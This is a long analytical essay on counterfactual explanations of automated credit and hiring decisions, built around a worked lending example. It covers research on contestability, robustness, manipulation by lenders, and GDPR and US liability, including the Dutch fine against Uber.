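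Some counterfactuals, such as "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview", may justify a review by themselves. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired either if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. The software ranks the statement about experience higher because it involves the smallest change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may still rely on the statement about race, because similarity depends on context and any measure of it can be disputed. On their view, a person may rely on a counterfactual whenever the changed input is one that the organisation should not use and the result depends on it robustly enough to trigger a review.

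A complete answer can be long because the employer has to test combinations of attributes. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might have made no difference, while being a white man would have got her the interview. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote worry about how much computation this takes. For an ordinary credit or hiring model, the worry seems exaggerated, because a computer can run 1,023 versions of one file very quickly, and the employer need only report those that change the outcome. A bigger obstacle is that many models don't take race as an input but use a postcode, which can stand in for it.

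Race, sex and age are also the inputs that advice for next time leaves out, because people can't easily change them. Huang and Grote conclude that the inputs useful for contesting a decision hardly overlap with those useful for recourse, so we shouldn't expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes. Their conclusion is convincing for discrimination but less so for mistakes in the data, because Ana can both raise her income and dispute the income the lender recorded.

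A counterfactual can also show someone that a sound general pattern doesn't apply to them. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation he gets is that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sound because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he has a good argument that he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

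He can make that argument only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own illness, and because the hospital happened to mention his diet. Ana might be in a similar position if she has lived at her address for only two years because her employer promoted her and moved her to its head office. Short residence may predict missed repayments in general, but in her case it reflects a secure job. She would probably think of saying so if the letter stated that 8.4 more years at her address would have been enough, but the sentence about income would not prompt her to.

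### When the file is wrong

Huang and Grote are more sceptical about counterfactuals when the mistake is in the data or the calculation. They describe a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. The bank may have mistyped a figure, relied on old data or used the wrong formula for the ratio. If it told her the ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already lower. But a search for counterfactuals isn't especially likely to pick the input that is wrong.

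The table shows this for two cases, each with a different mistake in Ana's file. In the first, the missed payment belongs to another customer. In the second, the missed payment is hers, but the lender has recorded her income as €2,200 when she earns €2,500.

| What the letter states | Would Ana spot the false missed payment? | Would she spot the wrong income? |
|---|---|---|
| €1,050 more monthly income would have been enough | No | No |
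| A monthly income of €3,250 would have been enough | No | No |
| Credit use of 18% would have been enough | No | No |
| No missed payment and €300 more income would have been enough | Yes | No |
| No missed payment and a monthly income of €2,500 would have been enough | Yes | Possibly |
| We recorded an income of €2,200, 2 years at your address, one missed payment and credit use of 60% | Yes | Yes |

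A counterfactual shows Ana that her income was recorded wrongly only if it gives an income she already has, so actual amounts are more useful than differences such as "€300 more". A list of the recorded data shows her both mistakes.

The nearest counterfactual can omit a false entry even when that entry alone caused the refusal. Suppose Ana used only 45% of her credit limit. Her score would be 323 with the falsely recorded missed payment and 353 without it, so the lender would have approved her if its records had been right. With the typical spreads used earlier (€800 for income and one for missed payments), removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, while the €675 of extra income she would need is only 0.84, so the letter would list the higher income instead of the false entry.

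Huang and Grote propose that the bank ask applicants directly whether its record of them is correct and up to date. This takes less work than any search for counterfactuals and can also expose small mistakes. It works less well for inputs that the bank has calculated. Aisha may not notice that a ratio is wrong, so the bank should also show her the debts and income used to calculate it.

### Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision is wrong

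A review may still confirm the refusal, so Freiesleben, Meding and König ask in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* what evidence should lead an organisation to reverse its decision. They judge a lender's decision by the lender's own standard. If it has chosen to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, a refusal is wrong when the correct values of the applicant's inputs imply a chance above that threshold.

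By this standard, counterfactuals are weak evidence. The researchers trained a decision tree on German credit records and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The model would have approved that person if they had requested 1,382 instead of 1,344. Nobody would expect asking for slightly more money to help, and two almost identical requests should presumably get the same answer. The model evidently made a mistake, but the mistake may be that it would approve the larger request, not that it refused the smaller one.

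In an example adapted from their proof, Ben has a 20% chance of repaying, and Carla, whose inputs are almost the same, has a 26% chance. A faulty model doubles both figures, to 40% and 52%, so the lender refuses Ben and approves Carla. Ben's counterfactual describes someone like Carla, so he may well complain that the decisions are inconsistent. He would be right about that, but the lender was correct to refuse him and wrong to approve Carla.

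Two other common methods, LIME and Anchors, have similar proven limits. LIME approximates the model near the applicant with a simple formula, and Anchors finds conditions under which the result almost never changes. Each can reveal that the model makes errors somewhere near the applicant, but most models do.

Their decision tree was poor because they deliberately let it overfit. It classified 68% of the test records correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for roughly 70%. Counterfactuals as absurd as the one about 1,382 are probably rarer in models that lenders use. The proof doesn't depend on that tree, but it covers only mistakes in estimating who will repay. The researchers set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, and a counterfactual about race can justify a challenge whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Huang and Grote also set a lower standard,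 requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review, and Ben's complaint might meet it.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. One is proof that the lender used wrong data and that the correct data would have changed the result. Ana can't meet this standard by showing that her missed payment was recorded in error, because her corrected score of 338 is still too low, but the error would give her a good case for a review.

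Disagreement between equally good models is another kind. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced models that perform about as well but judge some people differently. Suppose the lender trains ten such models on the same data, and six refuse Ana while four approve her. If approval is right, six of them are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, four are. So at least 40% of the models are wrong whatever the truth is, and unless the lender has a reason to trust its own model more than the others, the chance that it is wrong about Ana is also at least 40%. In general, and assuming that the data are correct:

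Chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

A counterfactual doesn't give Ana this information. She may be far from the threshold in the lender's model and well above it in several others.

The third kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce earlier drafts of the essay, and Ana can produce a permanent employment contract. The researchers argue that people should be able to see their data, try other inputs and submit further evidence, and that the GDPR arguably gives them these rights already. Their argument for disclosing disagreement between models has the weakest legal basis, because it depends on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and the duty to minimise errors.

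### What legal experts and users made of explanations

There is little evidence on how people react to these explanations. For *The explanation dialogues*, State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated decision on a bank customer's credit application. These included SHAP attributions and contrastive explanations, which describe similar cases with a different outcome. They received nine valid questionnaires, interviewed six legal professionals, and grouped the answers into themes that emerged from the material.

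The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgment of whether an explanation complied depended closely on how far it helped people exercise their rights. With only nine hand-picked experts, the study can't show how lawyers in general would judge a counterfactual, and it considered only the GDPR. But the experts' criterion is much the same as the CJEU's, and it counts against a letter that only tells Ana how to do better next time.

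Attempts to match explanation methods to legal requirements have also had disappointing results. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined several areas of law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. It concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly in how correctly their explanations describe the model and how confident one can be in those explanations. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an article on the blog SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

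Lay users may do better with ranges than with single values. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input within which the result would have been different. For Ana, it might be "a monthly income of at least €2,700 together with credit use of 38% or less". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such explanations on 236 people recruited online. The participants estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

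In the first 20 tasks, participants saw the model's prediction and then estimated the house's true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those with no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals seemed to help a little, but the effect could have been chance (p = 0.079). In the next 20 tasks, participants predicted the model's output for a new house, and no group did significantly better than another. In a final round, participants who had received interval counterfactuals chose to rely on the model more often than those with no explanation, as long as they could see all the information about the house.

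Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation, so their description of interval counterfactuals as superior goes beyond their results. Their study also didn't measure the ability to contest a decision. A refused borrower needs to notice when the model is wrong, and relying on it more could make her less likely to do so. The researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they can't tell whether the extra trust was justified. Experiments in which some participants have to find a false entry in their file would better test the ability to contest.

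### Justifying a decision instead of explaining a model

Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that lenders should justify their decisions instead of offering counterfactuals. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and connect them in an argument that the parties can attack, but nobody expects her to describe the mental process behind her decision. When she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should face similar expectations.

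On this view, a lender should give Ana the facts it relied on, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument from those facts and rules to the refusal. Górski calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can comply formally without giving the customer anything she can use.

One important benefit of the proposal for Ana is that the lender would have to justify counting her years at an address. It would have to claim that short residence makes people less likely to repay, and she could answer that her employer had moved her. A counterfactual doesn't commit the lender to that claim. But much of Górski's evidence comes from lawyers who struggled with outputs such as highlighted passages of text, so it doesn't show that people struggle with a sentence about income. He also accepts that an explanation can support a legal challenge, for example by showing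 that a model discriminates by age.

A lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how the software reached its result. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a good argument for refusing Ana is not enough if the lender refused her for another reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications but warns that they may state falsehoods. It is safest to give Ana the data and the counterfactuals along with the justification, so that she can compare them.

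### Letting people put their own questions

If the lender can't know which counterfactual Ana needs, she could choose it herself. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have tested his suspicion about the personality test and then asked whether the result depended on his race. The employer would have had less control over what he learned, and he could have drawn on knowledge of his own life without first revealing it. Freiesleben and colleagues also support queries, mainly to find out whether a mistake in the data affected the decision.

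Ana can contest the refusal more easily if the lender's answers include her score. If she asks what would have happened without the missed payment and the lender replies only "refused", she may conclude that the payment is irrelevant and drop the matter. If the lender replies "338 points, refused", she learns that the missed payment lowered her score by 30 points. She could then ask what would have happened with no missed payment and her true income of €2,500, and the answer would be "350 points, approved".

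Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries because unrestricted ones could expose the model or other people's data. People therefore need to choose their queries well, but may not know how. Huang and Grote compare such a person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them could be the cause. A case worker could advise, as a doctor would, whether to start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the queries across different kinds of input. A case worker employed by the lender would have a conflict of interest, so a consumer advice centre or an ombudsman might be a better employer.

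Defenders can reply that all this sacrifices the main advantages of counterfactuals. Some philosophers oppose a right to an explanation because it demands more openness than people expect from human decision-makers, or because lay people lack the statistical knowledge to use what they are told. A single counterfactual seems to answer both objections. A computer can produce one with little computation, and children learn to reason about what might have been sometime between the ages of five and twelve.

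Huang and Grote answer that understanding a counterfactual is easier than recognising it as evidence. Yaojun could follow the sentence about his diet without medical knowledge, but he needed that knowledge to see that it helped him. They concede that case workers and repeated queries cost money, may conflict with business secrets, and could help privileged people game the system. They leave open how much of this is acceptable. But they point out that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions test models as they test medicines, leave the individual unable to do anything about her own case.

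For credit, the cost may be modest. The German parliamentary committee estimated 20,000 challenges a year at 15 minutes each, which comes to 5,000 hours nationwide. If a case worker spent two hours on each person, the total would be 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time jobs. More people would probably contest decisions with this help, but even ten times as many would be a small expense for the credit industry. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants a week might find it harder to afford.

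### A procedure for selecting counterfactuals

A lender that wants its letters to support both contesting and recourse could proceed as follows.

1. Set the rules before looking at any particular refusal. The lender should decide once, for all applicants, how to measure distance, which inputs the search may change and how many results to report. An auditor can then check whether each letter followed the rules.
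2. Show the applicant every input with its recorded value and its source, and ask her to report mistakes. For inputs that the lender calculated, it should also show the figures behind them.
3. Give several counterfactuals, so that every input that lowered the score appears in at least one. Ana would read that an income of €3,250, credit use of 18% or 10.4 years at her address would have been enough, and so would no missed payment with an income of €2,500. The letter should point out which of these changes she could realistically make before applying again.
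4. Offer a handful of queries, expressly including inputs that the lender should not use. Ana could ask about her sex, age or postcode, separately or together, and the lender should report the new score as well as the new decision. If the model doesn't use an input, the lender should tell her so, and add whether it has checked its decisions for differences between groups, because another input may stand in for the missing one.

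If a model has hundreds of inputs, the third step would be unreadable, so the lender could limit the counterfactuals to the ten inputs that lowered the score most and put the full list of data in an annex. The lender should not leave out an input merely because the applicant can't change it.

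## Checking that a counterfactual is true and stays true

Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "With credit use of 18%, we would have approved you." She may read three claims into that sentence: that the model would have approved her at 18% when it refused her, that the lender will approve her if she reapplies with credit use of 18%, and that paying off most of her card is a reliable way to get the loan. A search for counterfactuals establishes only the first claim. Whether she gets the loan next time also depends on whether the lender changes its model or threshold, and on what else changes in her life.

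### Testing what the model would have answered

The lender can check that a counterfactual is faithful by running the model on the changed inputs and seeing whether the result is different, but some methods omit this step. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared eight methods of computing counterfactuals for small neural networks. One of them, ROAR-LIME, searches LIME's simplified version of the network instead of the network. On home-equity credit data, 7% of its counterfactuals were false when it produced them, because the changed inputs left the network's answer the same. On data about wine quality, 27% were false for the same reason.

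The test should cover everything that leads to the decision, not just the model. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the last three months, whatever their score. A counterfactual that brings such a person to 350 points may then be correct about the model, but the lender would still refuse them.

### Stability and monotonicity

People also draw conclusions about inputs other than the exact ones in the letter. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year for two years. By then she will be older and have a higher income, and she assumes that neither will count against her.

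The researchers define three properties that would justify such assumptions. Let f be the score, t the threshold, x the person's inputs and x′ the counterfactual.

- Monotonicity: increasing input j beyond its value in the counterfactual never leads to a refusal. In symbols, f(x′ + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ is one unit of that input.
- Stability of the counterfactual: each input has a range around its value in x′, and the model approves every combination within those ranges.
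- Stability around the input: each input has a range around its value in x, and for everyone within those ranges the model refuses now but would approve after the same change. In symbols, f(z) < t ≤ f(z + x′ − x) for every such person z.

Ana's formula is monotone in income, meaning that more income never lowers her score. But the counterfactual of €3,250 is not stable. It brings her to exactly 350 points, so she would fail if her credit use rose from 60% to 61%. Searching for the smallest change generally has this weakness in models whose scores vary smoothly, because the smallest change only just reaches the threshold and leaves no room for anything to get worse.

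Complex models can also lack monotonicity. The researchers trained a random forest to predict whether Californians had a high income. For one person, working more hours produced the favourable prediction, but working even more hours reversed it. A bank's customer can't tell from a counterfactual whether the bank's model behaves like this.

The researchers also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. A customer who knows only that the model would approve one exact combination of inputs can't rule out any set of decisions about a finite number of other people. A range of approved values solves this problem, but monotonicity in one input does not. The proof assumes that the customer knows almost nothing about the type of model. Ana would learn much more from the same counterfactual if she knew that her lender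 just added up points.

### What an explanation card would state

An explanation card is a counterfactual together with the conditions under which it holds. One example uses German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The bank advises an applicant without savings to save 100 DM. According to the card, this works as long as the applicant has more than 100 DM saved and does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5.

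The condition about the checking account is useful, because someone who visits a bank to open a savings account might well open a checking account too. Another card recommends getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25, but includes the condition that the person's education does not go beyond a master's.

These cards are illustrations, and the researchers did not measure how often counterfactuals are unstable. They took the ranges from single decision trees, where the ranges can be read directly. Finding reliable ranges for a neural network is harder. The researchers also did not test whether customers understand the cards, which they leave to future studies.

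For Ana, the lender could start from an income of €3,500, which gives her 360 points, and divide the 10 spare points between income and credit use:

> We would have approved you if your monthly income had been €3,500. We would also have approved you with any monthly income of €3,400 or more, as long as your credit use was no more than 66%, you had lived at your address for at least 2 years and you had no more than one missed payment. This explanation is based on the model and threshold we used on 5 December 2026, and we may change either.

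### Ana follows the advice and fails

Suppose Ana repays enough of her card debt to bring her credit use down to 18%, and applies again a few weeks later. Her score is now 350, as the lender promised in its letter. But the lender has since raised its threshold to 365, so it refuses her again. The letter was true when the lender sent it. A card listing ranges for her inputs would not have helped, because her inputs all stayed within those ranges.

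The lender could have protected Ana by adding a safety margin. To allow for a 15-point rise in the threshold, it would have had to ask her to reduce her credit use to 3% instead of 18%, or to raise her monthly income by €1,425 instead of €1,050. If she had met either target and the threshold had stayed at 350, she would have done more than she needed to.

In another version, the lender changes nothing, but Ana moves to another city for the job that pays €3,250. She loses the points for her address and scores 340. The card would have helped here, because it lists two years at her address as a condition.

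### How often counterfactuals survive a new model

By 2021, Rawal and colleagues had shown that counterfactuals can fail when the data change, and Pawelczyk and colleagues had shown that they may not hold for another, equally good model. Others then developed "robust" methods, which look for counterfactuals that should still hold after such changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one for random forests, by Forel and colleagues (2024), that treats whether a counterfactual will still hold after retraining as a matter of probability.

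The results were hard to compare because each group chose which changes to test its method against. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore tested every counterfactual on the same 200 altered versions of the network that had produced it. They retrained some versions from a new random starting point or on resampled data. For others they added or deleted data, changed some labels, used different training settings or a different architecture, or slightly altered the network's weights. The table shows some of the results, with the size of each change measured in typical spreads and averaged over the inputs.

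| Method | Still valid, home-equity credit | Average change, home-equity credit | Still valid, breast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest neighbour in the data | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| APΔS, which tests small random changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| BetaRCE, which tests a set of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RobX, which tests small random changes to the inputs | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |

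On the credit data, ordinary counterfactuals failed almost half the time. Resampling, the most disruptive change, altered only about 5% of the networks' predictions on average across the datasets. Counterfactuals fail more often than predictions change because they lie right at the threshold, where a small shift can reverse the decision. A lender therefore can't conclude that the counterfactuals in its old letters are still true just because a new model makes nearly the same decisions.

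RobX and BetaRCE require changes more than twice as large as the 2017 method does. APΔS seems to avoid these larger changes on the credit data, but it is less dependable. On the tumour data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the weights, which is what it tests for, but only 11% remained valid after retraining from a new starting point. So a vendor's claim that its counterfactuals are robust means little unless the vendor specifies the kind of model change. None of the 200 versions had a different threshold, so these figures don't show how often a case like Ana's 365 points would occur.

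### The passage of time and competition

Advice can also stop working while the model stays the same, because people's circumstances change. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this by adding trends and seasonal swings to data on loan applicants. Advice from a version of the 2017 method with a small safety margin worked for 92% of people at step 50 of the simulation, 46% at step 60, 50% at step 70 and 13% at step 100. On an income dataset, it still worked for 88% at step 100.

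A larger margin helps, but the researchers prove that a strong enough trend can overtake any fixed margin. The lender can't solve this by sending new advice when the old advice expires, because the new advice also takes time to follow. The researchers propose forecasting the person's inputs and basing the advice on the forecast. On the loan data, the success rate at step 100 was 72% with this method, compared with 39% for the best alternative, but the results varied widely between runs.

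All these percentages depend on the trends the researchers chose. Banks have records of people who reapplied after being refused, but they rarely publish them, so how often real borrowers follow such advice and are still refused is much less certain than the simulations might suggest.

Where places are limited, the advice itself can raise the threshold. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated rounds in which a fixed number of applicants succeed. The system recommended that everyone else reach the most recent threshold. Many did, new applicants joined, and the threshold rose. Of those who reached the recommended target and reapplied, only about 40% got in. The researchers trained software to set higher targets, which made the advice more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it. This problem is probably more serious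 for jobs and university places than for loans, because a lender can usually approve more borrowers if more qualify.

### Sharing the risk between lender and applicant

Safety margins put the whole burden on the applicant, and that burden may be heavier for some groups than for others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets and found that more robust advice tended to direct people towards combinations of inputs already common among successful applicants. These combinations mostly reflect how the majority lives, so the advice was often harder for members of other groups to follow. For example, an employer's robust advice might favour a formal degree and leave a self-taught programmer with no realistic way to get the job.

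Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the organisation do part of the work. Since developers usually have several equally good models to choose from, they could deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If each new model would honour Ana's letter with probability p, and the lender trains k models independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 50%, the chance that Ana's advice still works under at least one model is 87.5% with three models and 99.9% with ten. The lender can't achieve these rates for everyone at once, though, because the model that suits Ana may fail someone else. When the researchers picked the single model under which the most advice still worked, the improvement was greatest where about half the advice would otherwise have survived, and small where almost none would have.

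As a simpler remedy for Ana, the lender could keep its old model and threshold available for six months to anyone who received a letter. The lender would accept slightly more risk on a small number of loans. Neither remedy would help her with other lenders, but a safety margin might.

### Models built to give misleading counterfactuals

A dishonest lender could design its model so that the search for counterfactuals gives misleading results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) for the 2017 method, for DiCE and for two related methods. These methods start from the person's own inputs and can get stuck before they reach the nearest counterfactual. The researchers trained neural networks so that the search stopped at a distant counterfactual even though a closer one existed. A small, specific change to the starting inputs led the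 same search to the closer one.

In the loan example, the lender could give men much easier targets by secretly altering their files before running the search. The alteration included changing a man's age by half a year. An auditor who ran the search on unaltered files would find targets about as demanding for men as for women. With German credit data, the alteration made the favoured group's targets about half as demanding. In a model that predicted violent crime in US communities, it made them 20 times less demanding, and the model was nearly as accurate as one built without this manipulation.

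Rerunning the counterfactuals would not expose this, because each one is true. An auditor who can query the model has a better chance of detecting it if she runs the search from many slightly different starting points. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage in the crime model fell from 20-fold to 1.2-fold. Using fewer inputs or a smaller model also helped. An exact search would avoid the problem where feasible.

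Later work is less encouraging for auditors who have to rely on the explanations. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied selective disclosure by organisations whose models are not rigged. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the organisation's own criterion. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often could not detect this, because ordinary choices of settings changed the explanations more than deliberate selection did. An organisation can also wait until it has seen the results to announce a criterion that favours the counterfactual it wants. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards.

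*ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic system in which a lender commits to a fixed set of model weights and proves to the customer, without revealing the weights, that it used them to compute the explanation. The system was designed for LIME explanations, but a similar proof for counterfactuals would stop a lender from explaining one model while using another. The proof would not expose a rigged model, because the lender could commit to that model and compute everything correctly.

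### Raising the score without becoming a safer borrower

De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that scores applicants by the number of books their family owns. An applicant could buy 1,000 books and get in without learning anything. Similarly, Ana could lower her credit use to 18% by getting a higher credit limit instead of repaying any debt.

Advice that people can follow without becoming safer borrowers is also more likely to stop being correct. Suppose many applicants raise their credit limits and then default as often as before. When the lender retrains its model, low credit use predicts repayment less well than it did. The lender halves the deduction to 0.5 points per percentage point of credit use and lowers the starting score from 300 to 275, so that someone who uses half their limit scores the same as before. With credit use of 18%, Ana now has 275 + 88 + 10 − 30 − 9 = 334 points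 and is refused, even if she reached 18% by repaying her debt.

The lender should still mention credit use in its explanation, but it should advise the applicant to repay the debt rather than to reach a certain percentage. For some inputs, such as years at an address, the lender has no comparable action to recommend. If staying at the same address doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, the lender should reconsider using that input.

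### Checks before and after sending the letter

1. Rerun the changed inputs on the production system, with the values rounded as they appear in the letter. Include the current threshold and any rules that apply after scoring. If the result is still a refusal, correct the counterfactual or leave it out.
2. Vary the other inputs. Test a house move, slightly higher credit use and another missed payment, as well as going further than the letter asks. State the ranges within which the counterfactual holds, and name the likely changes that would defeat it. Repeat the search from several starting points to see whether there is a much smaller change.
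3. Before deploying a new model or threshold, run it on every counterfactual sent in the past year. If many fail, choose another model of similar quality, keep the old rules for people who received a letter, or write to them before they spend more money and effort.
4. Record the model version, threshold, date, search settings and random seed with each letter, so that someone else can reproduce the result. Put the date in the letter too, and say either how long the lender will honour the counterfactual or that it makes no such promise. The record may also matter if a customer later claims that she relied on the letter.

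## Liability for missing, false and relied-upon explanations

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. It is the second-largest GDPR fine yet, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the EDPB's official summary, describes how Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

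The authority found that Uber had violated Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions and had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations counted as automated because no human took part in them. The French regulator had received the original complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

The authority did not divide the fine between the two breaches, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In December 2023 the same authority fined Uber €10 million for transparency failures alone, which suggests that poor information accounts for the smaller part of the €825 million. One of those failures was that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging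 van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). Article 13 concerns what a company tells people in advance, so neither fine is a precedent for punishing a bad explanation of one person's result.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes the fraud suspensions. Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Large fines are often reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land cites an analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines annulled or under challenge.

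The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these articles. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the limit was about €1.78 billion, and the authority fined it a little under half of that. A lender with a turnover of €100 million would face a limit of €20 million.

### Damages under the GDPR

The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation for lost income have to claim it themselves. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

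Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and non-material harm such as distress. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a claim requires an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove that she suffered some.

In March 2026 the CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler*, a case about an optician's newsletter, that a breach of the right of access can itself give rise to a claim for damages, according to eh.at's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, a law firm's commentary. Ana's lender could therefore owe her damages for failing to answer her request, even if it was right to refuse the loan. However, a controller may refuse a request that someone makes only to claim compensation afterwards, according to the CJEU's press release, *A request for access to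 one's own personal data may be considered* (2026). The man in that case had signed up for the newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. A lender would struggle to show that someone it had just turned down asked why only to claim compensation.

The most useful case on the amounts at stake is LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a first-instance judgment against a German credit agency. A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused her, some without giving a reason. The agency had told her which data it held and which scores it had sent, but she couldn't tell which items had counted against her or how much. The court awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness this caused. It limited the award because the banks might well have refused her even if the agency had followed the rules.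 She had asked for at least €5,000 and lost on most of her other claims, so she had to pay three quarters of the costs.

The court also ordered something close to a set of counterfactuals. For every score that had led to a refusal, the agency had to state what the score would have been without each item of data. If several similar items, such as a run of credit inquiries, made no difference individually, it had to give the score without the whole group. LG Bayreuth took the idea from paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and considered this approach transparent enough because it shows people what to avoid.

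Applied to Ana, the order would produce these figures.

| Item left out | Ana's score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 220 | Refusal |
| Years at address | 298 | Refusal |
| Missed payment | 338 | Refusal |
| Credit limit used | 368 | Approval |

The list covers every item, so Ana would notice a missed payment that wasn't hers. It is a poor guide for her next application, because she learns that her income was worth 88 points but not how much income she needed. An order to provide such a list is also precise enough to enforce. The Bayreuth order requires one number per item, whereas Germany's Federal Court of Justice found the Dresden orders against SCHUFA too vague in October 2026.

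A false entry can cost a company money too, though usually not much. In *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) left in place a €500 award against a mobile phone company that had passed a customer's data to SCHUFA.

### Inaccurate and vague reasons in the United States

A US lender that gives no reasons, or the wrong ones, owes the applicant her actual losses under the ECOA. A court may also award her legal costs and, in an individual case, punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower.

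The leading case is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). The company refused to finance a man's car, telling him that his "credit references are insufficient". A federal appeals court held that this reason was not specific enough, since he couldn't tell from it what was wrong with his credit history. The company had also breached the FCRA by failing to disclose that it had used a credit agency's report. Most courts now read a 2003 amendment as barring private lawsuits over FCRA notices, which leaves such breaches to government agencies.

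Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it and corrects it once discovered. A misprinted income might qualify. A lender that never tested whether its attribution software identifies the right factors would have a much weaker case, because testing is the reasonable procedure for preventing that kind of error.

### Who answers when several companies hold the facts

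Suppose three things went wrong with Ana's application. A credit agency attached another customer's missed payment to her file, and the lender relied on it. The vendor software that the lender uses to write its letters also generated one stating that €2,900 a month would have been enough, when the real figure was €3,250.

Under the GDPR, the agency and the lender are both controllers, each for its own processing. The agency is responsible for the mixed-up record and any score it calculated from it. The lender is responsible for its decision and the letter, including the wrong figure, because a controller avoids damages only by proving that it is not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. If both are responsible for the same damage, Ana can claim the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

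The vendor's liability to Ana depends on what it does with her data. If it runs the model for the lender on its own servers, it is a processor and owes her damages only if it breached a processor's duties or ignored the lender's instructions. If it sold the software and never handles her data, the GDPR gives her no claim against it.

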